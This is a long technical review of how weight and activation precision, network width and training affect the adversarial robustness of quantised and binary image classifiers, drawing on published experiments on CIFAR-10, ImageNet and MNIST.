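| 1,600 | 12,800 | 847 | 7% |

A full-precision neuron would receive the same push without the rounding noise. If the clean sum also grows in proportion to n, widening the network shrinks the noise as a share of that sum but leaves the push's share unchanged. Width could then make a low-precision network as robust as a full-precision one, but no more robust. Capacity could therefore still help even if rounding error is the weakness, because extra neurons may average that error out.

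Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for the input of a whole classifier. If the decision boundary is flat or slightly curved, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the classification, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

In Tarawneh's experiments, wider networks also had less noise, though the reduction didn't match the 16-fold fall expected from simple averaging. In plain networks with 32, 128 and 512 neurons per layer, the growth of squared amplification per layer fell from 2.05 to 0.25 to 0.03, a nearly 70-fold fall. In networks with shortcuts, it fell about 11-fold. The experiments tested random noise, not adversarial attacks.

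The averaging depends on the jumps being independent. If a wider layer consists of exact copies of the old neurons, all the copies cross their thresholds together and the noise grows as fast as the push. Tarawneh found that, with six-bit rounding on clean images, new errors neither cancelled nor reinforced the errors from earlier layers to any great extent. But an attacker can try many different changes and keep one whose jumps reinforce each other. Even a little freedom to choose the change helps the attacker considerably. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times as large as the best one. If, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* claims, the attacker's change "interacts constructively" with the rounding error at every layer, width will average out less of that error than the table suggests.

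The other important assumption is that the clean sum grows like n, which requires weights that line up with the signal. Random weights do not. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks before training, when the weights are still random. With sign activations and no biases, two inputs with correlation C have a correlation of

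(2/π) · arcsin(C)

in the next layer. Start with two inputs that differ by 1% of their size. By this formula, the difference is about 11% after one layer and 38% after two. More width cannot help, because the formula already assumes infinite width. Activations with more than two levels also amplify very small differences without limit, though the effect is weaker. Here the clean sum grows only like √n, as fast as the noise does, so the noise never becomes negligible. How much a trained network gains from width thus depends on how far training has aligned its weights with the signal.

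### Limiting each layer's gain

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Defensive Quantization, limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, or gain for short, without adding neurons. The gain of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' gains. A disturbance could grow 18-fold over 16 layers if each had a gain of 1.2, but it could not grow if each had a gain of 1 or less.

For a layer with weight matrix W, the gain is the largest singular value of W. Computing this repeatedly during training would be too slow, so the researchers add a penalty to the loss:

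(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is zero, every singular value is 1, and the layer can rotate its input but not stretch it. Plain binary weights cannot satisfy this condition, because a row of n weights of ±1 has length √n instead of 1. The weights in these experiments were not binary, even where the activations had only one bit.

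The table gives the accuracy of WRN-28-10 with and without the penalty (β = 0.001), on clean images and under FGSM with ε = 8.

| Activations | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
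| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

This is strong evidence that the weakness is not simply a shortage of capacity. The penalty raises the one-bit network's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 51.3% without adding neurons or weights. Some of that gain has little to do with attacks, since the network without the penalty classified only 42% of clean images correctly. But the five-bit network was as accurate as full precision on clean images, and it still gained over 21 points under attack. With the penalty, rounding even helps slightly, adding 0.7 to 2.7 points over full precision.

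Under PGD the gains are much smaller. Without adversarial training, the full-precision network kept 1% accuracy at ε = 8 and the one-bit network with a penalty kept 4%. There are also signs of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks, but under transferred PGD at ε = 8, accuracy was 64% for the full-precision network and 50% for the one-bit network. At ε = 16, transferred FGSM left the one-bit network with 40% accuracy, slightly less than the 42% under white-box FGSM.

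The results after PGD training are more convincing. The one-bit network with a penalty kept 50% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 8, compared with 44% for the full-precision network without the penalty. Its accuracy under transferred attacks also rose. Since the researchers did not report a PGD-trained full-precision network with the penalty, the six-point difference may come entirely from the penalty rather than from rounding.

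Another of their experiments suggests that PGD training may remove most of the amplification problem. They trained ResNet-18 on PGD inputs and rounded its activations to two bits without any penalty. Accuracy under white-box PGD was 48.9%, only 1.6 points below full precision, although clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points and accuracy under transferred attack by 6.1. After strong adversarial training, then, rounding activations leaves a much smaller gap for either width or the penalty to close.

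### Rounding the input pixels

Panda and colleagues rounded the pixels before they reached the network. Their two-bit version replaces a pixel value I with

64 · ⌊I/64⌋ + 32

where the brackets mean rounding down, so the only possible values are 32, 96, 160 and 224. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images in this form, without adversarial training, and attacked it with FGSM.

| Pixels | Network | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
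|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Binary | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.9% | 38.6% |
| 8-bit | Full precision | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
| 2-bit | Binary | 81% | 80% | 80% | 36.7% |
| 2-bit | Full precision | 82% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |

With pixels rounded to two bits, the binary network does as well as the full-precision one up to ε = 16. Panda and colleagues conclude that capacity does not limit robustness in this case, because rounding means an attack needs a larger change to alter the rounded image.

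These scores do not fit the calculation above. If pixel values are spread fairly evenly within their steps, a change of 8 moves one pixel in eight to a new level and a change of 16 moves one in four. The average change in the first layer's input is then the same as without rounding, so ε = 16 should lower accuracy clearly more than ε = 8. Yet accuracy is practically identical at both and then collapses at ε = 32, which is half a step.

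That is what one would expect if FGSM had altered pixels that were already rounded, and the network then rounded them again. Each pixel would start in the middle of its step, 32 away from either threshold, and the second rounding would erase any smaller change. The MNIST results follow the same pattern. With two-bit pixels, the wide binary network scored 96.4% on clean digits, 96.4% at ε = 0.1, 60.7% at ε = 0.2 and 62.3% at ε = 0.3. On the 0 to 255 scale, these values of ε are 25.5, 51 and 76.5. The first is too small to move a rounded pixel to another level, and the other two both move it by one level. Panda and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the pixels before the attack, and this explanation does not account for the drop of one to three points between clean images and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10.

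If this explanation is correct, the matching scores can't be used to judge the effect of capacity, because an attack that rounding removes before the first layer harms neither small nor large networks. A real attacker would change the image before it is rounded, when many pixels lie close to a threshold and a small change could push them across it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran a much stronger test on CIFAR-10, using a 40-step attack with a smooth substitute for the gradient of the rounding function. At ε = 2, a quarter of the smallest value in the table above, a network trained on rounded images without adversarial training kept 46.4% accuracy with two levels per colour channel and 28.1% with eight, compared with 4.2% without rounding. Rounding the pixels therefore helps, but far too little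 to make 80% at ε = 8 believable for four levels.

Rounding the images added almost nothing to adversarial training. At ε = 8, an adversarially trained network kept 45.5% accuracy without rounding. Retraining it on rounded images raised accuracy to 47.2% at best, and lowered it to 38.3% when the images were rounded to two levels.

On MNIST, by contrast, rounding pixels to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 0% to 80.9%. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, far from the threshold between the two levels. In a typical image, an attacker could push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across it. Chen and colleagues proved that 96.4% of the test digits would survive any attack with ε = 0.1. The colours in photographs are not so clearly separated, so many of their pixels lie within an attacker's reach of a threshold. Results on MNIST therefore greatly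 overstate how safe rounding is for photographs.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights cannot turn an attacker's small shift into a jump, as rounding activations can, but it does move the decision boundary. Researchers disagree about whether this improves robustness. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites one study that found an overall improvement and another in which robustness neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of bits.

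Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, argue that higher-precision weights improve clean accuracy by letting the decision boundary follow the classes more closely, but also let the boundary run closer to the data. They trained MNIST networks with 100 hidden neurons and weights of one to ten bits, then attacked them with FGSM. More bits gave higher accuracy when ε was below 0.01, but above that fewer bits were better, and binary weights were the most accurate.

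Gorsline and colleagues' geometric model divides the input space into cells that shrink as precision grows. The average distance from a data point to the boundary is then proportional to 2^(−q), where q is the number of bits per weight, so each extra bit halves it. The model assumes that the network uses all its precision to make the cells smaller, and the measured robustness was much higher than the model's lower bound. The advantage of binary weights under large attacks may also be partly due to gradient masking, which Gorsline and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for some of their results.

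They also tested a task that needs a very intricate boundary to separate two interlocking spirals of points. With one-bit weights, the network was right only about half the time even without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Here coarse weights did leave the network unable to do the task. But the hidden layer always had 100 neurons, so the experiment does not show whether a wider layer would have been enough.

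*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) measured how far rounding moves a trained network's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, rounding the weights to six bits lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 5.3% of the network's decisions. Among the fifth of images with the smallest gap between the two highest logits, it changed 24.5% of decisions, which made up about nine in ten of all the changes. If rounding shifts each logit by at most η, it can change a decision only where that gap is 2η or less.

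Kiselev also tried to prevent these changes by choosing the rounding to preserve the logit gaps of images near the boundary. With four-bit weights, the share of such images whose two leading classes changed fell only from 36.0% to 35.6%, with some loss of accuracy. With three-bit weights, the method made the boundary match the original less closely.

Rounding can move the decision boundary without bringing it closer to the data. Kiselev estimated the distances for a network with one hidden layer on a small set of handwritten digits. At full precision, a tenth of the images lay within 0.181 of the boundary. This figure was 0.185 with four-bit weights, 0.131 with three-bit weights and 0.045 with two-bit weights. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% at full precision to 97.3%, 96.4% and 87.8%, respectively. Very coarse weights brought the boundary closer, the opposite of what Gorsline and colleagues'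 model predicts. This may be because Kiselev rounded the weights after training, whereas Gorsline and colleagues rounded them throughout training, when the remaining weights can still compensate.

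## Whether width favours binary or full-precision networks under ordinary training

According to both the capacity and rounding-error accounts, extra width should help binary networks more than full-precision ones. A 2023 experiment on photographs narrowed both kinds of network and found the opposite, but weaknesses in its design leave the result open to doubt.

### Seven binary methods on two datasets

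The experiment is part of *ARBiBench*, which Peng Zhao and colleagues published in December 2023. They trained ResNet-18 at full precision and with seven methods that make weights and activations binary. These ranged from the plain method of Courbariaux and colleagues to newer ones with learned multipliers or thresholds. They attacked these networks in ten ways. To compare networks with different clean accuracies, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images.

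The table shows these normalised accuracies, with the lowest and highest values among the seven binary networks. The white-box average covers FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two forms of PGD. NATTACK and Square use only the network's output scores, while Boundary and Evolutionary use only its predicted class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binary |
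|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box average | 32.16% | 6.08–20.77% | 14.22% | 27.09–50.54% |
| FGSM | 56.68% | 14.54–43.56% | 13.96% | 22.01–47.66% |
| PGD | 7.87% | 0.00–4.64% | 2.46% | 5.72–26.33% |
| NATTACK | 7.10% | 1.34–15.91% | 0.29% | 1.49–5.36% |
| Square | 18.20% | 17.48–28.44% | 0.14% | 1.49–10.39% |
| Boundary | 63.67% | 68.09–74.84% | 79.31% | 66.61–71.88% |
| Evolutionary | 37.79% | 78.51–81.66% | 49.46% | 79.11–84.03% |

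On CIFAR-10, every binary network has a lower white-box average than the full-precision one. Gradient masking can't explain this, because it would make the binary networks look more robust than they are. But on ImageNet, every binary network has a higher average than the full-precision one.

For the white-box attacks on ImageNet, the paper's text gives a perturbation size of 0.003, but the caption of its table gives 0.03. The smaller value must be right, since Zhao and colleagues also write that attacks of size 0.03 reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.003 is about 0.77, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. So at the usual ε neither kind of network has any robustness on ImageNet, and the binary networks lead only under much weaker attacks.

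Dividing by clean accuracy also favours the binary networks here, because they classify only 54% to 60% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69% for the full-precision network. But this does not explain the reversal, because multiplying the clean accuracy back in still gives average accuracies under white-box attack of 15% to 27% for the binary networks and 10% for the full-precision network.

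Gradient masking may explain part of the plain binary network's advantage. That network has by far the highest white-box average on ImageNet, at 50.54%, and keeps twice as much accuracy under PGD as the next best binary network. Under NATTACK and Square, which don't use the network's gradients, it ranks second to last of the seven networks. We would expect this pattern if its gradients were misleading, though the comparison is loose because the two groups of attacks used different values of ε. The full-precision network still does two or three points worse than the plain binary network under both NATTACK and Square.

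Zhao and colleagues also conclude that binary networks resist black-box attacks better on both datasets, but this overstates their results. Binary networks resisted the Boundary attack on ImageNet less well than full-precision ones, and some of the largest gaps come from attacks that failed. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Evolutionary attack left the plain binary network with 81.66% accuracy, while PGD with the same limit on each pixel left it with 2.83%. Nearly all the images that survived the Evolutionary attack must therefore have adversarial inputs that the attack did not find.

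### Narrowing both networks

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 small images each, while ImageNet has a thousand classes of about 1,200 larger images each. To find out which difference reverses the order, Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-10. Its ten broad classes, such as fish, bird and snake, each merge five ImageNet classes to reach 6,000 images. They then compared a full-precision ResNet-18 with a plain binary one under PGD.

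The full-precision network was more robust than the binary network whether images were 224, 128 or 32 pixels square, but the result depended on the number of images per class. The full-precision network was more robust with 6,000 images per class. The gap narrowed as that number fell, and the binary network was more robust once there were only 1,200.

ImageNet does not have enough photographs to fill many classes with 6,000 each, so the researchers could not test the effect of the number of classes directly. They reasoned that extra classes strain a network's capacity, so they kept the ten classes and reduced the capacity instead. At full width, the full-precision network was more robust. At a quarter of the width, which leaves about a sixteenth of the weights, the gap almost closed. At an eighth of the width, with about a sixty-fourth of the weights, the binary network was more robust.

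When both networks are made eight times as wide, the binary network goes from ahead of the full-precision one to behind it. The extra width therefore helped the full-precision network more, which contradicts the compensation argument.

Panda and colleagues' MNIST networks showed the opposite trend, but they were attacked with FGSM, which can fail against a wide binary network simply because its logits are large. PGD on photographs is the harder test, so the ImageNet-10 result deserves more weight if the crossover is real.

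### Why the crossover is uncertain

The main problem is dividing by clean accuracy, which inflates the score of a network that has little accuracy to lose. In an extreme case from another field, Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked small networks that use EEG recordings of brain activity to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. One full-precision network classified 57.39% of clean recordings correctly and 22.83% under PGD. After Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of its weights, it classified 25.96% of clean recordings correctly, hardly better than guessing, and 24.01% under PGD. On the normalised scale, the original network scores 40% and the pruned network 92%. Rehman and Shafique interpret the pruned network's result as a sign of too much compression, not robustness.

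A milder version of this could have happened on ImageNet-10. Cutting the width to an eighth probably reduced the binary network's clean accuracy more than the full-precision network's, which alone would raise the binary network's relative score. Zhao and colleagues list clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for the narrowed networks, and they present the width results as curves without numerical values. The full-width result is more reliable, because dividing by clean accuracy probably favoured the binary network, if either, and the full-precision network still scored higher.

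The result is also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues did not correct their attack for gradient masking, which could distort the trend in either direction. Large logits, which can weaken PGD, are more of a problem in wide binary networks. If they weakened the attack here, the wide binary network was even less robust than it seemed, and the true trend is stronger evidence against the compensation argument than the measured one.

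Rounded activations could have the opposite effect. In the first block of ResNet-18, a neuron has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs at full width but 72 at one-eighth width. If the inputs cross their thresholds independently, the rounding noise, relative to the shift the attacker causes, is √8, or about 2.8, times as large in the narrow network as in the full-width one. The straight-through gradient does not account for this noise, so it may guide attacks less well in the narrow network, making that network look more robust than it is. Running a corrected attack at each width, along with one that uses no gradients, would show which effect is larger.

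An appendix experiment in the same paper shows how inaccurate PGD can be as a measure of a binary network's robustness. The main benchmark and the width tests use only ordinary training, but here Zhao and colleagues also trained a plain binary and a full-precision ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 inputs perturbed by PGD. The figures are again normalised.

| Network, trained on PGD inputs | Under PGD | Under Square |
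|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 52.80% | 55.29% |
| Binary | 68.01% | 22.22% |

The binary network is 15 points more robust than the full-precision network under PGD. But Square, an attack that doesn't use the network's weights, reduces its accuracy to 22.22%, not far above the 17.48% it kept without adversarial training. Most of its 68.01% accuracy under PGD must therefore be due to gradient masking. The appendix table has a copying error, since another row repeats the binary network's Square results exactly, but the text confirms that PGD training barely helped the binary network against Square.

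PGD worked properly against the ordinarily trained binary network on CIFAR-10, reducing its accuracy to 2.83%, while Square reduced it to 17.48%. This makes it less likely that gradient masking badly distorted the full-width result on ImageNet-10, where training was also ordinary. There is no comparable evidence for the narrow networks.

### Data and capacity together

The test with fewer images per class fits the capacity explanation better than the width test does. The bit-counting argument implies that a smooth fit needs only a fifth as many bits with 1,200 images per class as with 6,000. A binary network that had too few bits for the larger set might therefore have enough for the smaller one, while a full-precision network that already had enough would gain nothing.

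But the theorems count all the training examples, not the examples per class. ImageNet has 1,200 images in each of a thousand classes, or about 1.2 million in total, which is twenty times as many as the largest version of ImageNet-10. Binary networks should therefore fall much further short of the bits they need on ImageNet, yet that is where they beat full-precision networks. The width test is just as hard to reconcile with the theorems, since an eighth-width binary network has the fewest bits and should be the least robust.

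However, the theorems apply only to networks that fit their training labels closely, and a narrow binary network on ImageNet-10, or one of normal width on ImageNet, may not. Such a network's decision boundary could be fairly smooth because it has not learned the finer distinctions. This would help explain why binary networks are more robust than full-precision ones on ImageNet, where their clean accuracy is 9 to 15 points lower, but less robust on CIFAR-10, where it is only 2 to 3 points lower. It is not the whole explanation, because the binary networks trained on ImageNet with XNOR-Net++ and the plain method have almost the same clean accuracy, about 54.5%, but white-box averages of 27.79% and 50.54%.

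In 2025 Jiehua Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published a journal version of *ARBiBench* that covers more architectures. It confirms the reversal, with binary networks less robust than full-precision ones on small datasets and more robust on large ones. They now use information bottleneck theory to explain the reversal by dataset scale and network capacity together.

In this theory, a good layer keeps what its input reveals about the correct label and discards the rest. If X is the input, T the layer's activations and Y the label, training should make

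I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

as small as possible. Here I(X;T) is the mutual information between X and T, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other, and β sets how much the label matters. A layer of k binary neurons can hold at most k bits about its input, so binary activations force a network to discard detail, and a narrow layer forces it to discard more.

This theory might explain the results on ImageNet-10. With few images per class, a full-precision network may learn details that match a class only by chance in the training set, and an attacker can exploit them. A binary network has less room for such details. With many images per class, the full-precision network learns which details to ignore, and the binary network is at a disadvantage because it has discarded useful information. Widening the binary network would give it more room for the chance details and so remove its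 protection. This explanation illustrates how the theory could apply; Zhang and colleagues did not derive it.

"Large-scale" is ambiguous in this explanation. ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10 in total but far fewer per class, and the controlled test suggests that the number per class is what matters. Saying that binary networks benefit from more data would therefore get the effect backwards.

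Discarding information may not help, either. Nothnagel and Geiger examined 375 binary networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). According to a summary by the research news site PulseAugur, the networks often compressed their inputs late in training, but compression was not consistently associated with better performance on new data. The relationship depended on the task, architecture and regularisation method. This is only an indirect objection, because performance on new clean data is not the same as robustness.

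*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared the effects of dataset size and model size in image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. But the study used attacks such as random changes, masks and image corruptions, and resistance to those may not carry over to PGD. It also didn't include binary networks, so it can't show whether they gain more from size than full-precision networks do.

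### Low-precision networks tested in 2025 and 2026

The newer evaluations compare precisions in fixed architectures, without varying width, and several use 8 bits, where rounding has little effect. They still show how large a gap width would have to close.

For image models on microcontrollers, the gap in robustness between 8-bit and full-precision networks depends almost entirely on the attack. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), by Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, cites earlier tests by Costa and Pinto in which the Square attack left an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy and its full-precision counterpart with 6.1%. Huckelberry and colleagues ran a transfer attack, using 50,000 queries to train a full-precision substitute and PGD at ε = 8/255. The 8-bit network kept 38.0% accuracy and the full-precision one 40.2%. Before any attack, the two networks' accuracies were within half a point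 of each other.

They describe their attack as specific to quantised hardware, but its effect on the two precisions is nearly the same. On a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, accuracy on the transferred PGD images was 75.7% at 8 bits and 74.4% at full precision. The direct attacks, by contrast, did badly against the 8-bit network.

Rehman and Shafique found even smaller differences in their EEG networks, using PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. The first of their two architectures kept 22.83% accuracy at full precision, 22.57% when rounded to 8 bits after training, and 22.52% when also trained with rounding. The second kept 42.39% at full precision and 42.08% at 8 bits. To check for gradient masking, they attacked the 8-bit versions of the first architecture with inputs transferred from the full-precision network. Accuracy was 22.78% and 22.70%, slightly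 higher than under direct attack, so there was no sign of masking.

The two EEG architectures have almost the same clean accuracy but differ by about 20 points under attack, so the choice of architecture mattered far more than the choice between 8 and 32 bits. Because rounding lost only 0.3 points, extra width had nothing to make up, and neither result can support or refute the argument that width compensates for binary weights.

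Sensitivity to architecture also limits tests of coarser networks. In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues designed a network for microcontrollers with mostly three-valued weights. The network takes up 410 KB, compared with 4 MB at full precision, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under attack was on average 8.3% higher than that of a standard benchmark model. But the benchmark model has a different architecture, so the advantage could come from the design rather than the coarse weights.

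Ayaz and colleagues also offer a proof that their training software makes networks robust. The proof relies on training passing each layer's Jacobian backwards through the network. Ordinary training does this too, without keeping the Jacobian small, so the proof does not show that the software protects networks better than ordinary training.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) is more careful about this problem. Weightless networks store their responses in lookup tables instead of computing weighted sums, and they receive each input as a set of bits. The controlled tests on MNIST vary only either the number of bits per input or the method of producing them. The architectures compared also differ in capacity, and the paper treats those comparisons as descriptive only.

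*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) varied the coarseness of the input encoding in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Moving from a scale of 2 to a finer scale of 8 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5% but reduced accuracy under every attack to nearly zero. This suggests that coarse inputs protect a network, but the coarser encoding is also more random, which could account for some of the apparent robustness. In Galloway and colleagues' stochastic networks, randomness kept accuracy under attack high largely because the attack stopped too early. Testing the coarse encoding with many more attack steps, and averaging the gradient over many random encodings, would help to separate the effects of coarseness and randomness.

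## How much of the gap extra weights close under adversarial training

Low-precision networks should be most likely to run short of capacity under adversarial training. The early evidence that extra weights help came from MNIST, mostly with FGSM attacks. Tests on colour images with iterative attacks show a smaller benefit, and the result depends on whether the networks being compared have equal numbers of weights or equal memory.

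### Binary ensembles with two and five members

Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, trained small residual networks with binary weights on PGD versions of CIFAR-10 images. Activations stayed at full precision, and each layer had a multiplier equal to its average absolute weight. The weights became binary gradually, by a method called Binary-Relax. If w is the real-valued weight and b the scaled binary value nearest to it, the network uses

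(λb + w)/(λ + 1)

where λ starts at 1 and grows. With w = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the weight in use is 0.35 when λ is 1 and 0.47 when λ is 9. For the last part of training, the network uses b alone. Binary-Relax did 0.9 to 1.7 points better under an iterative attack than the older BinaryConnect method.

The extra capacity came from averaging the outputs of several 20-layer networks, trained jointly, each with random noise added inside its blocks. The ensemble resembles one wide network with no connections between its parts, so its weight count grows in proportion to the number of members, whereas ordinary widening multiplies the count by the square of the widening factor.

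All three attacks used ε = 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Iterative FGSM, which is much like PGD without the random start, took 20 steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 50 steps and measured distance by the largest change to any pixel.

| Members | Weights | Precision of weights | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 million | Full | 78.31% | 56.61% | 49.00% | 66.84% |
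| 1 | 0.27 million | Binary | 69.60% | 47.17% | 43.89% | 58.79% |
| 2 | 0.54 million | Full | 80.10% | 57.48% | 49.36% | 66.73% |
| 2 | 0.54 million | Binary | 72.58% | 49.29% | 44.72% | 60.36% |
| 5 | 1.35 million | Full | 80.64% | 58.14% | 50.32% | 66.96% |
| 5 | 1.35 million | Binary | 75.40% | 51.60% | 46.91% | 61.52% |

Under FGSM, a single binary network is 9.4 points behind a single full-precision one. Doubling its weights recovers 2.1 of those points, and multiplying them by five recovers 4.4, a little under half. Under iterative FGSM, the strongest of the three attacks, the gap is 5.1 points. Doubling the weights recovers 0.8 points, and multiplying them by five recovers 3.0.

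The full-precision network also improves with more members, but by less than the binary network. At equal weight counts, the gap under iterative FGSM narrows from 5.1 points with one member to 4.6 with two and 3.4 with five, which is still two thirds of the original gap.

The extra weights don't seem to improve resistance to attack specifically. In all six rows, accuracy under iterative FGSM is 62% to 63% of clean accuracy. Larger ensembles are better classifiers in general, and their accuracy under attack rises in proportion to their clean accuracy. Li, Wang and Xin likewise conclude that rounding the weights does not in itself make a network more vulnerable.

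Low precision reduces accuracy on clean images much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. With ordinary training, a 20-layer network whose weights were each −1, 0 or +1 times a multiplier classified 90.5% of clean images correctly, against about 92% at full precision. After adversarial training, the figures were 68.3% and 76.3%. This fits the view that adversarial training needs more of a network's capacity, although the shortage affects accuracy on clean images as much as on attacked ones.

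Doubling the weights by adding layers, from 0.27 to 0.56 million, slightly widened the gap for networks without the added noise. Accuracy under iterative FGSM rose from 40.7% to 43.3% for the binary network and from 46.7% to 49.9% for the full-precision network, so the gap grew from 6.0 to 6.6 points.

Adding depth may be a poor way to use extra weights in a binary network. Xue, Lu and colleagues argue in *Fast and Accurate Binary Neural Networks based on Depth-Width Reshaping* that rounding errors build up from layer to layer, cancelling part of the benefit of each added layer. The number of weights is proportional to depth times the square of width, so a network with half the depth can be about 1.4 times as wide with the same number of weights. Reshaping binary networks in this way raised their clean accuracy by up to 1.7 points with a similar amount of computation. They ran no attacks,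 so it is unknown whether width would also help more than depth under adversarial training.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the ensemble results. The networks' activations are smooth enough for gradient-based attacks to work, and attacks transferred from other networks were less effective than direct ones. Under iterative FGSM, the two-member binary ensemble kept 44.7% accuracy when attacked directly, 52.7% when the adversarial inputs came from a three-member binary ensemble, and 55.7% when they came from the full-precision counterpart. The noise inside the networks could still weaken the direct attack somewhat, since each step follows a single noisy gradient.

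### The same networks compared by memory

The two-member binary ensemble has twice as many weights as the single full-precision network but uses a sixteenth of the memory. Its 0.54 million one-bit weights take up about 68 kB, whereas the full-precision network's 0.27 million 32-bit weights take up about 1.1 MB. The ensemble's 7.3-point loss under FGSM therefore looks worse when the networks are compared by number of weights than when they are compared by memory.

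Some results in the same paper come much closer to an equal-memory test, although Li, Wang and Xin do not present them that way. The table lists their plain networks, all trained on PGD inputs without added noise. The memory figures come from the weight counts, at two bits per three-valued weight, and leave out the small multipliers.

| Layers | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
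|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 32 | 1,080 kB | 76.30% | 51.19% | 46.72% |
| 20 | 0.27 million | 1 | 34 kB | 66.81% | 43.37% | 40.72% |
| 34 | 0.56 million | 1 | 70 kB | 70.31% | 46.42% | 43.26% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 2 | 213 kB | 74.56% | 51.73% | 46.62% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 4 | 425 kB | 77.67% | 52.43% | 48.22% |

The 56-layer network with three-valued weights matches the full-precision 20-layer network under both attacks, using a fifth of the memory. With four bits per weight, the 56-layer network beats the full-precision 20-layer one on every measure, using about two fifths of the memory. On these figures, a deeper network with low-precision weights uses memory better than a shallower one with full-precision weights.

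The full-precision network leads again when it also has 56 layers. Li, Wang and Xin trained one with TRADES, a loss that penalises changes in the output under attack, and it kept 50.4% accuracy under iterative FGSM, 2.2 points more than the four-bit version. The comparison is inexact because the two networks were trained with different losses. The full-precision network also takes 3.4 MB, eight times as much as the four-bit one.

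The activations in all these networks are still 32-bit numbers, and a 56-layer network does roughly three times as much arithmetic per image as a 20-layer one. The deep low-precision network would suit a device short of storage, but might not suit one short of time.

On MNIST, the binary network does worse when the networks are compared by memory. These are the sizes of the fully connected networks that Panda and colleagues trained, again counting only the weights.

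| Neurons per hidden layer | Binary | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.19 MB | 6.2 MB |
| 6,144 | 14.8 MB | 472 MB |

The wide binary network was more robust than the wide full-precision one and used 1/32 of the memory. But at 14.8 MB, it used 2.4 times as much memory as the narrow full-precision network (6.2 MB), which it apparently beat only at the smallest ε. A binary network of 6.2 MB would have about 3,900 neurons per hidden layer, and Panda and colleagues did not train one that size. If robustness grows with width, that network would probably be no more robust than the 14.8 MB one.

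Galloway and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where their widest binary network did better than their narrowest full-precision one, even though the binary network had half as many bits in its hidden layers. Both MNIST results come from FGSM attacks, so the CIFAR-10 results deserve more weight.

None of these experiments holds memory fixed while varying only width and precision. To match the 20-layer full-precision network's 1.08 MB, a binary version would need about 8.6 million weights, or 5.7 times the width. The largest binary ensemble had five members and 1.35 million weights. Between one member and five, accuracy under FGSM rose by about 1.9 points per doubling. Reaching equal memory from a single member takes five doublings, which at that rate would add 9.5 points, almost exactly the original gap. However, the gain fell slightly, from 2.1 points for the first doubling to about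 1.7 per doubling after that, so a binary ensemble with equal memory might still be a little less accurate than the full-precision network.

### Four times as many weights at a quarter of the precision

The nearest thing to a deliberate equal-memory test uses 8-bit weights. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, compressed networks during PGD training and plotted their robustness against their size in bits. Their method, ATMC, writes each layer's weight matrix as

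W = UV + C

and limits the total number of non-zero entries in U, V and C. Each non-zero entry may take only a small set of values, which training also chooses. Training alternates between improving accuracy on attacked images, dropping the least useful entries and rounding the rest.

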